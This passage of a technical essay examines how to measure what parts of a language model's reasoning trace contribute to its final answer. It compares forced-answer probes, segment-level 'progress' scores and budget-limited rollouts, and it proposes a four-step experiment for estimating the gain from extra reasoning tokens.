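Smaller models needed more of their reasoning to settle on an answer to the same MMLU questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance, and its probe became much more accurate only in the second half of the trace. Whether reasoning is performative therefore depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), nearly all the models tested assigned a higher probability to their final answer when given more of their own trace, so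 they were using at least some of it.

### Progress from one segment to the next

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used forced answers to measure how much each part of a trace contributes. They divided traces wherever the model changed direction with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each segment, they told the model that time was up and had it answer. They define the progress made by segment z after earlier text c as

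progress = J(μ | c + z) − J(μ | c),

where J is the chance of a correct answer and μ is the model when it has to answer at once. This is the advantage formula with a different policy doing the continuing. Because μ doesn't reason and the model that writes the trace does, progress need not average zero. Over a whole trace, it adds up to the rise in forced-answer accuracy.

Qu and colleagues applied the measure to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces. Accuracy rose steadily in traces with 6 to 10 segments, but in traces with 41 to 45 it often stayed flat and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several forced answers did better than letting the model continue.

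Selection probably explains part of the flat curve, because the longest traces tend to be those whose early segments failed. The result shows that these long attempts used their tokens poorly. Some of them eventually succeed, though, so stopping every attempt at ten segments would lower accuracy by an amount the result doesn't measure.

Rewarding progress during training helped a little. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0% when training rewarded only the final answer. On AIME 2024, the trained model needed about a fifth as many tokens as the original to reach the same accuracy.

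### What forced answers miss

Forced answers give a good plan little credit until the model has carried it out, as *Thought Anchors* found for the conversion to decimal. Interrupting a model also puts it in an unfamiliar situation. On AIME problems, Su and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% right with no written reasoning but only 17% right when they capped its reasoning at half the usual length. Grok 4.1 still got 83% right with a tenth of its usual tokens. DeepSeek's result shows that accuracy after an interruption can fall below accuracy with no reasoning, which would make the first part of a trace look harmful even if the model needs it. Some of that drop may come from responses that hit the cap before stating an answer, so the figures don't show how much the unfinished reasoning itself misled the model.

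The wording of the interruption also matters. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that a request for "only the answer" may make the model process the question differently. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers lagged further behind probes in smaller models, possibly because the prompt was unlike what those models would write.

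A correct forced answer also doesn't mean that the outcome is settled. *Drop the Act* (2026) treats every step after the first correct forced answer as performative. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested what happens after a correct forced answer in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It ran eight continuations from each of 24 prefixes with correct forced answers, 12 from traces that later went wrong and 12 from traces that ended correctly. In the first group, 48 of 96 continuations succeeded, compared with 94 of 96 in the second. Because the forced answers were correct in both groups, only the rollouts showed that continuing was risky in the first.

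### How to measure the gain

Forced answers and full rollouts are two ends of one scale. Let V(s, b) be the chance of a correct answer if the model may write at most b more reasoning tokens after prefix s and must then answer. With b = 0, this is forced-answer accuracy. With no limit, it is the ordinary rollout value. The gain from a budget of B tokens on a question is then

V(s₀, B) − V(s₀, 0).

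The same idea can give credit to part of a trace. Take a piece a that is ℓ tokens long, and allow b further tokens both before and after adding it:

D_b(a) = V(s + a, b) − V(s, b).

Writing the piece and then b more tokens amounts to writing ℓ + b tokens from s. So if the model writes in the same way whatever the limit, the average of D_b over all the pieces it might write is

V(s, b + ℓ) − V(s, b).

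This is exactly what ℓ extra tokens are worth. With b = 0, D_b is Qu and colleagues' progress. With no limit, it is the advantage, and its average is zero. The numbers from the worked example give the following credit for the first 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens allowed afterwards | Average credit for the first 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0 |

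If those 1,000 tokens mostly set out a plan, forced answers show little gain from them because the model has no room to carry out the plan. Full rollouts show no gain because the model would have found a plan anyway. Allowing another 1,000 tokens before the answer shows how much it helps to have the plan early.

An experiment along these lines would have four parts:

1. Choose the questions without checking first whether the model's answers vary or improve with reasoning.
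2. Run the model on every question with several fixed token budgets, including zero.
3. Cut all the traces, right and wrong, at the same token counts. From each cut, collect forced answers, continuations with a fixed number of further tokens, and full rollouts.
4. Average over all traces before comparing the correct ones with the wrong ones.

The full rollouts provide a check on the experiment because their average should be the same at every cut. If it varies by more than sampling error, the experimenter has probably dropped some traces, such as the longest, or used different settings for the traces and the rollouts.

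Estimating an average also takes far fewer rollouts per prefix than studying single steps. With 500 questions and 16 samples each, average accuracy has a sampling error of at most about 0.6 percentage points.

Parts of this design already exist. In one version of their training method, Qu and colleagues stop the model at a random point and sample both immediate answers and continued reasoning from that prefix. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* collected both kinds of result, but for only 24 prefixes.

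Two additional experiments would make the results easier to interpret. Replacing some of the reasoning with dots, as Lanham and colleagues did, would test whether current models benefit from the extra computation alone. Running the older model with the same budgets would provide the score missing from Ord's comparison and show how much of the gain from longer reasoning was available before the new training.
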